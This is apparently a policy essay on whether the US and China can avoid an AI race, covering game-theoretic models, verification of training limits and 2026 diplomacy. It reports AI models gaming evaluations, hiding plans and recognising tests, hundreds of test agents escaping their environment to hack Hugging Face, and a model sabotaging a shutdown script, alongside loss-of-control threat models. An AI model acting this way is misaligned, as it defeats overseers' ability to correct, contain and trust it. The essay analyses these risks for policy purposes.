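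Doubts about whether a lead in AI would be decisive may not bring restraint. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity makes AI sound less frightening, but no country has given up electricity. Two governments persuaded that neither can dominate the other with AI would have one less reason to hurry, but they could still see an advantage in building it alone, since even a short lead could be worth a great deal in exports and profits.

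States would give up less under a limit on the most advanced systems than under a ban on all AI, because they could keep using the AI they already had. On the civilian side, they would lose only the extra value of more advanced systems. Suppose a superintelligence would bring civilian benefits worth 4 and cost 3 to build. Under a permanent ban on building it, each state would lose a net civilian gain of 1, plus any military gain. If a year's delay reduced the benefits by a tenth and left the building cost the same, each state would lose only 0.4 by waiting. A government might accept that loss for a modest reduction in danger, provided it could tell that its rival was waiting too.

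## Whether building superintelligence endangers its builder

A government might also hold back because it expected superintelligence to harm whoever built it. The usual fear is *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes in ways they cannot stop or reverse. If that system were powerful enough to dominate the world, the country that built it first would suffer along with everyone else.

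### The case that the winner loses too

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the usual case for racing and argue that it defeats itself. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman reason from those assumptions as follows:

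1. A rival that understands the stakes will see the project as a threat to its existence, and will try to steal the technology or attack before the builder finishes.
2. A system able to overpower every army could also overpower its builder's, if its developers lost control of it.
3. If the developers keep control, the few people who direct the system could overpower their own government.
4. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody builds, and will hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same.

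An attack by the rival is less certain than Katzke and Futerman suggest. They argue that a state could race without risking war only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, could not see the project, or expected to win. They see a problem with each case. There would be no reason to race against rivals who did not understand it, huge data centres are hard to hide, and a rival that expects to win must be so close that nobody has time to spare for safety. This leaves out a rival that understands the threat but thinks attacking a nuclear power would be even worse. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states that fell behind regularly turned to military conflict, but the players in a game risk nothing by attacking. Sarah Kreps, in an essay that Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable.

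It is easier to show that losing control of a superintelligence would be terrible than to show that it is likely. Katzke and Futerman take no position on the overall probability, and argue only that it is higher if superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. Rivals could match slow gains, so a decisive lead probably requires AI that improves extremely fast, and methods that control one generation of AI may fail on the next.

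Aschenbrenner answered that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety. That requires a government willing to do so and a long enough lead, since a country that is four months ahead would lose its lead if it stopped for six months to fix a problem.

The threat that superintelligence poses to a state's own institutions matters most to people who do not expect to control it. A ruler who does expect to control it may find the prospect attractive. But rulers also worry about their generals and their richest companies, and Katzke and Futerman think a coup would be far more likely if a small group controlled superintelligence. The leaders of a one-party state have as much reason to fear a coup as an American president does.

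Even if all three dangers are real, mutual restraint does not necessarily follow, as one of Katzke and Futerman's own examples shows. They suppose that the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad for the United States as losing control of its own, a US government that wants only to survive will build. It will hold back only if it can reduce the chance that China builds superintelligence to below 10 per cent.

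Verification might achieve that, and Katzke and Futerman say it could be "far from perfect". But imperfect verification would be enough only for a government that thinks the danger is large. If the United States saw just a 2 per cent chance of losing control, it would have to be 98 per cent sure that China was not building superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman expect such a project to stand out because, with today's methods, it would need the very largest data centres. But companies also use these for ordinary commercial models, so size alone would not identify a banned project.

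Their argument is also aimed only at people who believe the advantage would be decisive. A government that wants superintelligence for exports, medicine and a modest military edge does not share their starting assumptions.

### Racing, pausing and the size of the prize

Several researchers have tried to work out how much danger would stop a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that later ones build on. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does no harm.

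Suppose two bitterly hostile teams each have a capability equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, their choices lead to a 50 per cent chance of disaster. With five such teams, the chance is 80 per cent. With two teams half as hostile, it falls to zero.

If each team knows the other's capability as well as its own, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a team that can see a close rival cuts safety precautions to stay ahead. This complicates arms control, because an inspector who checks whether a rival is holding back may also learn how close it is.

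For the most hostile teams in this model, a rival's victory is exactly as bad as a disaster. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let a catastrophe be worse than even total defeat. They also give each of two states a plain choice between racing and pausing. Four quantities determine what the states do:

- The *capability gap* is the size of one state's lead over the other, and is 0 when they are level.
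- The *winner's advantage*, *W*, is how much worse off the loser is than the winner when nothing goes wrong. It runs from 0 to 1. A safe winner gets 1 and a safe loser gets 1 − *W*.
- The *cost of uncontrolled superintelligence*, *C*, is what everyone loses in a catastrophe, measured against the value of a safe win.
- *Uncertainty* is supposed to be doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. But the formulas always produce a winner, so in practice it measures how loosely capability and effort determine who that is.

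A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses and wins has none.

When two states are evenly matched, with *W* at 1 and uncertainty at 0.2, racing against a pausing rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by *e* to the power of 0.15/0.2, or about 2.1. This raises its chance of winning from 50 to 68 per cent. The table shows one state's expected payoff.

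| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.5 | 0.321 − 0.102*C* |
| **State races** | 0.577 − 0.102*C* | 0.425 − 0.150*C* |

Setting the two entries in each column equal gives the values of *C* at which a state changes its mind. For level states with this amount of uncertainty, the general formulas are:

- If the rival pauses, pause when *C* is above (*W*/0.15) × (1 − *e*^−0.75) × 0.5 − 1.
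- If the rival races, pause when *C* is above (0.85*W*/0.15) × (*e*^0.75 − 1) × 0.5 − 1.

With *W* at 1 these come to about 0.76 and 2.16. With *W* at 0.5 they come to −0.12 and 0.58.

| Winner's advantage | Both race | Each pauses only if the other does | Each pauses whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *C* below 0.76 | *C* from 0.76 to 2.16 | *C* above 2.16 |
| 0.5 | Never the only stable outcome, since *C* cannot be negative | *C* from 0 to 0.58 | *C* above 0.58 |

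A smaller prize therefore has the same effect as a greater danger. A state's payoff falls by *W* from victory to defeat, and by a further 1 − *W* + *C* from defeat to catastrophe. With these settings, states can settle on a mutual pause once the second drop is at least 0.76 times the first. Once it is 2.16 times as large, each state pauses whatever the other does. If *W* halves, the second drop needs to be only half as large to have the same effect. So a government that wants its rival to pause could try to convince it that coming second would be tolerable, which may be easier than convincing it that AI is deadly.

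A gap between the states makes restraint harder in one respect, because the follower may race to overtake a leader that pauses. Suppose the leader would win 73 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice, and *W* is 1. For any *C* between 0.70 and 1.57, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower races. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion".

### What counts as a pause

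The word "pause" is misleading here. When both states pause in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence and wins supremacy, but slowly and with no risk. That is closer to careful development than to the moratorium in the paper's subtitle.

The results are quite different if pausing means building nothing. Suppose that *W* is 1 and that each state values the status quo at 0.5, midway between victory and defeat. A state that races alone is then sure to win, so its expected payoff is 0.85 − 0.15*C*. It prefers the status quo only if *C* is above 2.33, about three times the earlier figure of 0.76. If the rival is already racing, halting yields −0.15*C* and racing yields 0.425 − 0.15*C*. Racing is then better at any value of *C*, so there is no longer a level of danger at which a state would halt whatever its rival does.

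An actual agreement might fall somewhere in between. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap on the computing power that developers may use to train a model, and notes that better data and algorithms would keep improving AI under the cap. The parties would also have to decide when to raise the cap. None of the past treaties Finke surveyed, including the BWC and the ABM Treaty, specified the conditions under which it would end. Finke recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out what would make further development safe. A state that expects to be behind its rival when that period ends has less reason to agree.

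The 15 per cent risk is another weak point. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, but it remains a judgement. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 10 per cent or more, though median estimates of extinction are often nearer 5 per cent. In the formulas, the 15 per cent also sets how much speed a state gains by racing. If racing brought the same gain in speed with only a 5 per cent risk, the thresholds would rise from 0.76 and 2.16 to about 4.3 and 9.6. A government with more confidence in its engineers than the surveyed researchers have would therefore race over a much wider range of values.

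Finally, both states in the model know *C*, while real leaders can only guess at it and may guess differently. If one government puts *C* at 0.5 and the other at 3, the first races, the second pauses, and the less worried government wins about two times in three. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they left this out. They also argue that concern is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded from 2023 onwards. This is evidence that people are worried, but not that any head of government would give up a lead. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

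### The first builder and the second

A shared danger discourages the first state to race much more than the second. In Roussel and colleagues' example, there is no risk of catastrophe if neither state races. The first state to race raises the risk to about 10 per cent, and the second raises it only from 10 to 15. The second state already faces most of the danger before it joins, and joining improves its chance of winning.

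The effect is even stronger in a model from RAND, an American research institute. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose between steady and accelerated development, and both suffer the same loss as soon as either accelerates. Suppose that coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 4. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 per cent, which is worth 0.2 × (10 − 4) = 1.2. If the shared loss is 1, the gain outweighs it, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If the loss is 2, it outweighs the gain, so they are in an assurance game and can both stay steady.

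But no loss, however large, would make a country stay steady once its rival has accelerated. The country suffers the loss either way, and accelerating too raises its chance of coming first from 30 to 50 per cent, which is again worth 1.2. Fear of a shared catastrophe can therefore support an agreement made before either state starts to race, but it does very little to restrain a government that believes the race has already started.

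Abraham and colleagues also model the game over many rounds, with some chance in each that AGI arrives. Until it does, the countries earn ordinary returns from the AI they have. If accelerating alone is worth 1.2 and the shared cost is 1, a country that accelerates alone gains 0.2 when AGI arrives. With a 10 per cent chance of arrival in each round, steady development needs to earn only about 0.02 more per round than accelerating alone to keep both countries from accelerating. With a 50 per cent chance, it must earn 0.2 more. An agreement to develop steadily is therefore easiest to reach while AGI still seems distant, but few leaders feel any need for one then.

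*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, likewise finds that adding existential risks that accumulate over time to its model could create conditions for cooperation. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely catastrophe must be before the first builder should hold back. A 10 per cent chance is enough if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1 per cent chance is enough if it is 99 times as bad. But in this model too, a state whose rival is building always does better to build.

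The post quotes Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments, who thinks this makes deterrence impossible. A state can hold nuclear weapons without using them and still retaliate if attacked. But if it keeps a promise not to build AGI, it has no way to retaliate against a rival that secretly builds one and manages to control it. Ash concludes that neither side will hold back unless it puts the chance of catastrophe well above 50 per cent. That figure is right only if the harm from catastrophe would be no greater than the benefit of winning. The worry about a secret builder is harder to dismiss, and it makes early detection as important as it was for the hydrogen bomb.

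Armstrong and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues and the LessWrong post all assume that only the winner's AI can cause the catastrophe. If each project instead had an independent 15 per cent chance of causing one, the first project would add 15 percentage points of risk and the second nearly 13, so the second builder would have almost as much reason to stop as the first. The LessWrong post's author agrees in a comment that, if a loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, pausing could be best whatever the rival did.

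The belief that superintelligence would be decisive strongly encourages states to keep racing. It makes winning seem more valuable, and it implies that the first system would prevent any later one from doing harm, so a second project adds little danger. A government that expected several powerful systems to coexist would see less to gain from winning and more danger with each new project.

American officials in 1969 could ignore suspected Soviet cheating on biological weapons because they thought an arsenal of their own would not protect them. Most supporters of an AI race, by contrast, expect that only building superintelligence first will protect them.

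### Evidence that could move a sceptic

A government that doubts the danger has more evidence to consider than it did in 2024. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes models that can tell a test from real use, exploit flaws in the way researchers score them, and learn to hide their plans to do so. Yoshua Bengio, who led the report, told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*) that some of these concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". If a model can recognise tests, its good behaviour in them is poor evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, which is a particular problem for anyone trying to reassure a government.

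In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports an investigation by METR, an AI safety group, which found that about 700 agents had taken part over six days. Around 1,200 had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files about how to get past a common test of hacking ability. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI labs can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside a testing environment.

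The agents broke out of their environment to get a better score on a test, not to gain power. This is roughly what theorists of loss of control had predicted, and it happened at a company with strong reasons to prevent it. A sceptic can still fairly call it a failure of computer security.

Expert opinion is another kind of evidence. According to Rendall and colleagues, 40 per cent of AI researchers in a 2023 survey saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. These researchers know how such systems work, but nobody has a record of successful predictions about superintelligence, and the survey predates the incidents of 2026.

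None of this shows that a future system would escape for good. The 2026 safety report, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), reserves the term "loss of control" for cases in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) judges that today's systems are not capable enough for that, and that the test results cover only some of the abilities required. The safety report finds too little evidence to say whether today's misbehaviour would grow into loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the available tests, rates the scenarios as only weakly plausible because the tests are immature, not because it found the risk to be low.

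Missile designers could test a radar against decoys without starting a nuclear war, but the only conclusive test of whether people can control a superintelligence is to build one. Governments will therefore probably have to rely on evidence from weaker systems, and they can interpret the same incident differently. Chinese officials might conclude from the Hugging Face attack that superintelligence is dangerous to build, or just that OpenAI is careless and a Chinese laboratory would do better. The second conclusion would give China a reason to want American companies to stop, but not to stop its own development.

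### The case that the danger is small or solvable

James Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully analyse superintelligence, since by definition people cannot yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine, without being improbable. The reply is correct, but a sceptical official can't use it to tell a real danger of this sort from an imaginary one.

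Other optimists expect a sufficiently intelligent system to work out what is right and act on it. Philosophers disagree about whether intelligent beings would converge on the same moral views, and a system that knew what was right might still not do it. A government that relied on this would be taking a large risk on an unsettled question in ethics.

A more practical hope is that engineers will solve the problem as they go, by studying and correcting each failure. In the Hugging Face case, they had a great deal to study in the agents' messages. This approach has worked for many technologies whose early accidents were survivable. It works less well if systems learn to hide their failures, or if capability grows so fast that nobody can recover from the first serious accident.

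Some people accept the danger and would still build superintelligence. One reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that building it quickly could let an individual leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, such a leader values a safe win so highly that *C* is small by comparison, even if the catastrophe is human extinction.

Better safety methods would reduce the danger of a race, but they would also weaken the reason to avoid one. In the calculation with *W* at 1, cutting the risk of racing from 15 to 5 per cent without slowing the race leads two states to race at some values of *C* where they would otherwise have paused. If *C* is 3, for example, both states pause when the risk is 15 per cent, and in the model there is no danger. When the risk is 5 per cent, both race and face that chance of catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues nevertheless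 think that cooperation on safety research might succeed even if other agreements fail, since it would improve the chance that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to control it. If the two states are going to race anyway, cutting the risk from 15 to 5 per cent reduces the chance of catastrophe by two thirds.

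## What Washington and Beijing appear to believe

In the autumn of 2026 the American and Chinese governments both said that people must stay in control of AI, and they agreed to warn each other about serious incidents. They also kept competing to build it. A leader gives up very little by talking about danger, so a government's actions are usually better evidence of what it expects from the technology.

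### The American record

The Trump administration began by treating AI as a race to win. In February 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he was not there "to talk about AI safety". In May the Commerce Department scrapped a Biden-era rule on the spread of AI, arguing that it would have stifled American innovation. In July the White House published a strategy titled *Winning the Race*. Dodge and Hochberg recount these steps in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) and complain that the strategy barely considers China's political aims.

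By 2026 the government was also restricting AI on security grounds. In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled, in language that Dodge and Hochberg call very vague, and Anthropic withdrew the models from public release. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly shown that users could bypass the models' safeguards.

Trump's remarks changed during the autumn. On 22 September he told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before meeting Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). Roytburg (2026) notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was proposing a formal warning system to China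 that same week. On 20 November, the day after another meeting with Xi, in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) also quotes him as saying of superintelligence that "it may be too super".

The administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, so when its officials use the term, they may not mean a system far beyond human ability.

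Bessent gave more detail the same day, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters report in AsiaOne, 2026). But he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks.

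That week the Commerce Department tightened its limits on chips. Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power from data centres abroad without importing the chips. The new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

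The chip controls are better evidence of American beliefs than the speeches are, because they cost American companies sales. They show that Washington puts a high value on denying China advanced chips, but they don't establish the motive. An official who wanted to dominate China would restrict chips, and so would one who only feared that a careless Chinese laboratory might lose control of its AI. Bessent's talk of keeping a lead suggests that the first motive is at least part of the reason.

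### The Chinese record

The Chinese government has talked more about cooperation. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a plan for governing AI internationally and proposed a new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. It started work in July 2026 with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. At the White House in September, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to ensure that AI "is always under human control". *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese account of those talks also said the two countries could jointly prevent people from misusing AI.

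On 16 November, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) warned in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. In the article, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance), Qing Yuan also wrote that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. Qiushi's website (求是网, 2026) repeated the warning word for word on 27 November, eight days after the Shenzhen meeting, in an extract titled *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?).

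Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. jacquesthibs is more cautious, because some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and some Chinese readers translate the key term as a looser "intelligence burst". Qing Yuan describes AI as a strategic technology leading a new industrial revolution and does not call for slowing down, but wants governments to draw red lines while leaving industry room to experiment.

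Outside the party press, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that worried researchers at Anthropic. Chinese companies seem less worried. The AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". Such self-improvement could lead to the explosion Qing Yuan fears. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies expect AI to match people but do not yet expect superintelligence. If so, they may underestimate both the potential gains and the danger.

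China is also trying to get more computing power. Dodge and Hochberg say both countries are putting "exponentially increasing levels of resources" into AI, and looser American chip controls were one of Xi's main requests in September. Yet according to Bessent, Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy with a licence, because they are trying to develop their own. Bessent has an interest in saying that the controls do China little harm, but if he is right, China is accepting weaker computers now to become independent later, which makes sense for a government preparing for a long competition.

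### The dialogue and the incident channel

The September summit produced one agreement that both governments announced. The White House said the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gave nearly the same terms. China's commerce ministry said Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had already held the first dialogue that week in New York.

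Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to say about them. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

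The governments described the Shenzhen meeting much less consistently. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says that the countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the two leaders. It does not mention the dialogue, the incident channel, Trump's guardrails or military decisions. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement that Bessent described. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

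Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Competing readings

The simplest reading is that both governments still expect to gain by leading in AI. The chip controls, China's effort to replace American chips and Bessent's insistence on a lead all support this reading. Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The military agreement is consistent with this reading, since a government that hopes to use AI to win a war also wants the AI to obey orders.

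A more hopeful reading is that the two governments are coming to share a fear of losing control. Official Chinese language has become more alarmed, and Trump went from rejecting guardrails to announcing some within two months. But "human control" can mean at least two things. Bessent was talking about whether a person must approve a military strike, while Qing Yuan was talking about AI that people can no longer stop. Two leaders could both endorse human control even if one of them was thinking only of military strikes. Roytburg also notes that Xi's wording in September closely matched what several speakers had told the UN Security Council the day before. It may therefore show only that Beijing knew what the audience wanted to hear.

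Even sincere fear may not lead to restraint. Qing Yuan stresses that the risks cross borders and that no country can contain them alone. In the first section's model, much of that harm is *h*, the loss a state suffers from its rival's project whether or not it has its own. A Chinese official who thinks this way has a strong reason to want American laboratories to slow down. Whether Chinese laboratories should also slow down depends on the risk they add, which Qing Yuan does not separate from the rest.

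Neither leader seems to reliably know what the other thinks. Trump claimed that China also wanted to leave AI alone, and within hours Xi stood beside him and spoke of a shared responsibility to manage it.

Dodge and Hochberg see Chinese proposals for regulation as a trap. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They add that China is behind in both models and chips, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. As evidence of bad faith, they cite China's record on trade agreements and a 2025 espionage campaign in which, according to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's AI to attack about thirty organisations.

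Their point about catching up is right for some agreements. Suppose China is seven months behind, as Finke assumes, and the two countries agree to a one-year limit. If both stop completely, the gap is still seven months when they resume. If the agreement instead caps AI at the level the United States has already reached, China can reach the cap in seven months and the American lead disappears. A government that cares mainly about the lead should therefore look closely at what an agreement limits.

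The claim that Beijing is eager for such an agreement has less support. Qing Yuan complains about export controls but does not propose a cap on training. The essay recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and building trust from there. Xi asked for more chips. These would be odd priorities if Beijing's main plan were to constrain American companies with a treaty, though it may think such a treaty is out of reach for now.

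Dodge and Hochberg also take the technology's dangers seriously. They describe a Palisade Research test in which an OpenAI model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when told to allow the shutdown. They conclude that controlling the spread of the best models is very important but that a treaty would not achieve it. A government can share the fear of losing control of the technology and still regard its rival as the bigger problem.

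### The developers' proposals

Some of the people building the technology want governments to slow it down. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the United States to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the UN Security Council to start with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He proposed that governments then build ways to verify each other's commitments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the council that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again.

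Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes American legislation that would require outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called this "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that companies would shape the rules for their own benefit. The objection has some force, since rich companies can most easily afford extensive testing, and a delay that binds every company lets the leader keep most of its lead. The proposal could still be good even if it is self-interested. However, the fears of American executives are not evidence of what either government believes, which is a more serious limitation for an agreement with China.

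### Checking chips and training runs

Each government could try to check what the other is doing without first deciding whether to believe it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work under an agreement led by the United States and China that could last for decades. The paper is by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates halting the development of superintelligence.

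Their agreement limits the number of calculations that developers may use to train a model:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² | No restriction |

The upper limit is low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times as many calculations as it allows to train R1, its January 2025 model. Kaplan writes that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, which could be up to a hundred times the limit.

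To enforce the limits, governments would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through company records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to monitored sites to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

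If each H100 performs roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, sixteen of them would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ calculations. A hidden cluster of 1,000, worth about $31 million at the same price, would need about 23 days. Inspectors could therefore overlook a few small groups of chips but not a medium-sized data centre.

Dodge and Hochberg think meaningful verification is impossible because the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email without any change that an inspector could see. This is a good argument against verifying how people use a model, but a weaker one against verifying a limit on training, which currently requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips. However, a government could switch chips from permitted to prohibited work, and the tamper-resistant devices that would detect this without constant visits still need development. Until they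 are ready, inspectors would have to spend long periods inside data centres that hold commercial and perhaps military secrets, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on algorithms, because better methods would keep improving AI under the limit. That would be harder to enforce, since inspectors can count chips but researchers can keep promising ideas to themselves.

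Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up the American lead and could leak sensitive information, and that the political will for it does not exist. They also think it cannot remain a two-country agreement for long. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a joint pause perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

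If the monitoring worked, each government would know that its rival was not training large models at the monitored sites. It still would not know whether the rival had lost interest in superintelligence or was complying only because it expected inspectors to catch any violation. That might not matter while the inspections remained effective.

### Judging whether the rival means it

A government's sincerity matters more where inspection is weak. An action is good evidence of sincerity only if a government trying to win would be unlikely to take it. Suppose one government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival would hold back if it could trust others to do the same, and a 70 per cent chance that the rival is trying to win regardless. The table uses illustrative numbers to show how three actions should change this estimate.

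| What the rival does | Chance of this if it would hold back | Chance of this if it is trying to win | New estimate that it would hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a speech about human control | 90% | 80% | 33% |
| Reports an embarrassing incident that nobody else knew about | 50% | 15% | 59% |
| Lets observers watch it stop its largest training run | 30% | 3% | 81% |

Speeches are weak evidence that a rival would join a mutual halt, because almost any government would make them. Stopping its largest run would be much stronger evidence, because that would be a sacrifice. If the rival does not stop the run, the estimated chance that it would join falls only from 30 to 24 per cent, because most governments willing to join a mutual halt would be afraid to go first.

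The third action also depends on the observers. A government trying to win would be willing to announce a halt that nobody could check, so the announcement alone would be weak evidence of sincerity. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was genuine, but the Soviet security service told Soviet scientists that it was false. Rivals therefore often need to check a state's conduct before its sacrifice can persuade them that it is sincere.

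Relaxing chip controls would set the United States back strategically, but Beijing could attribute the move to lobbying by chip companies. Similarly, China might decide not to buy American chips in order to become more self-sufficient. Stopping a project at home would be a clearer sign of what either government believes, because it has few other explanations.

Incident reports could be valuable if they contained something the other side did not know. Telling Beijing about an accident already in the newspapers would show only that the channel worked. A government could also exaggerate a danger to frighten its rival into slowing down, so a report would need enough technical detail for the other side to reproduce the failure. Silence would be hard to interpret, since there might have been no incident or somebody might have hidden one. Qing Yuan complains that countries already disagree about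 when to disclose flaws in AI systems, and that the confusion delayed the response to several incidents in 2026. Agreeing on what to report would be a modest but useful task for the dialogue.

Joint testing would show whether experts from both countries see the same danger in the same AI model. If Chinese and American testers agreed that a system had tried to escape its controls, each government would find it harder to dismiss the problem as the other's propaganda. But the tests would cover only the models that each side chose to share, and the best ones would probably stay secret. The tests might also reveal how close the competition was, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, that knowledge leads rivals to cut safety precautions.

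Scientists can explain their reasoning to one another in more detail than diplomats can. Repeated meetings might show whether Chinese researchers really expect superintelligence; jacquesthibs doubts that Chinese companies do. But the meetings could not show whether Xi agrees with the Chinese researchers or whether Trump listens to the American ones. The Pugwash meetings of the 1960s had the same limitation.

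The two governments would also need to understand each other's reasons when relaxing an agreement. Finke points out that a good test of when the danger has passed requires the parties to agree on what the danger was. A government worried about losing control would want evidence that developers could control more powerful systems, while one worried about unemployment or a rival's weapons would want different evidence. Finke considers asking a council of experts to decide, but expects governments to resist giving it so much power, especially if they disagreed with the council about the risks.

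Finke also recommends letting a party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far, and would give the other parties time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. A fixed end date carries a similar risk from developers inside the agreement. If they were confident that the limits would lapse, they could spend the last months preparing to restart at full speed, and much of that preparation might not break any rules.
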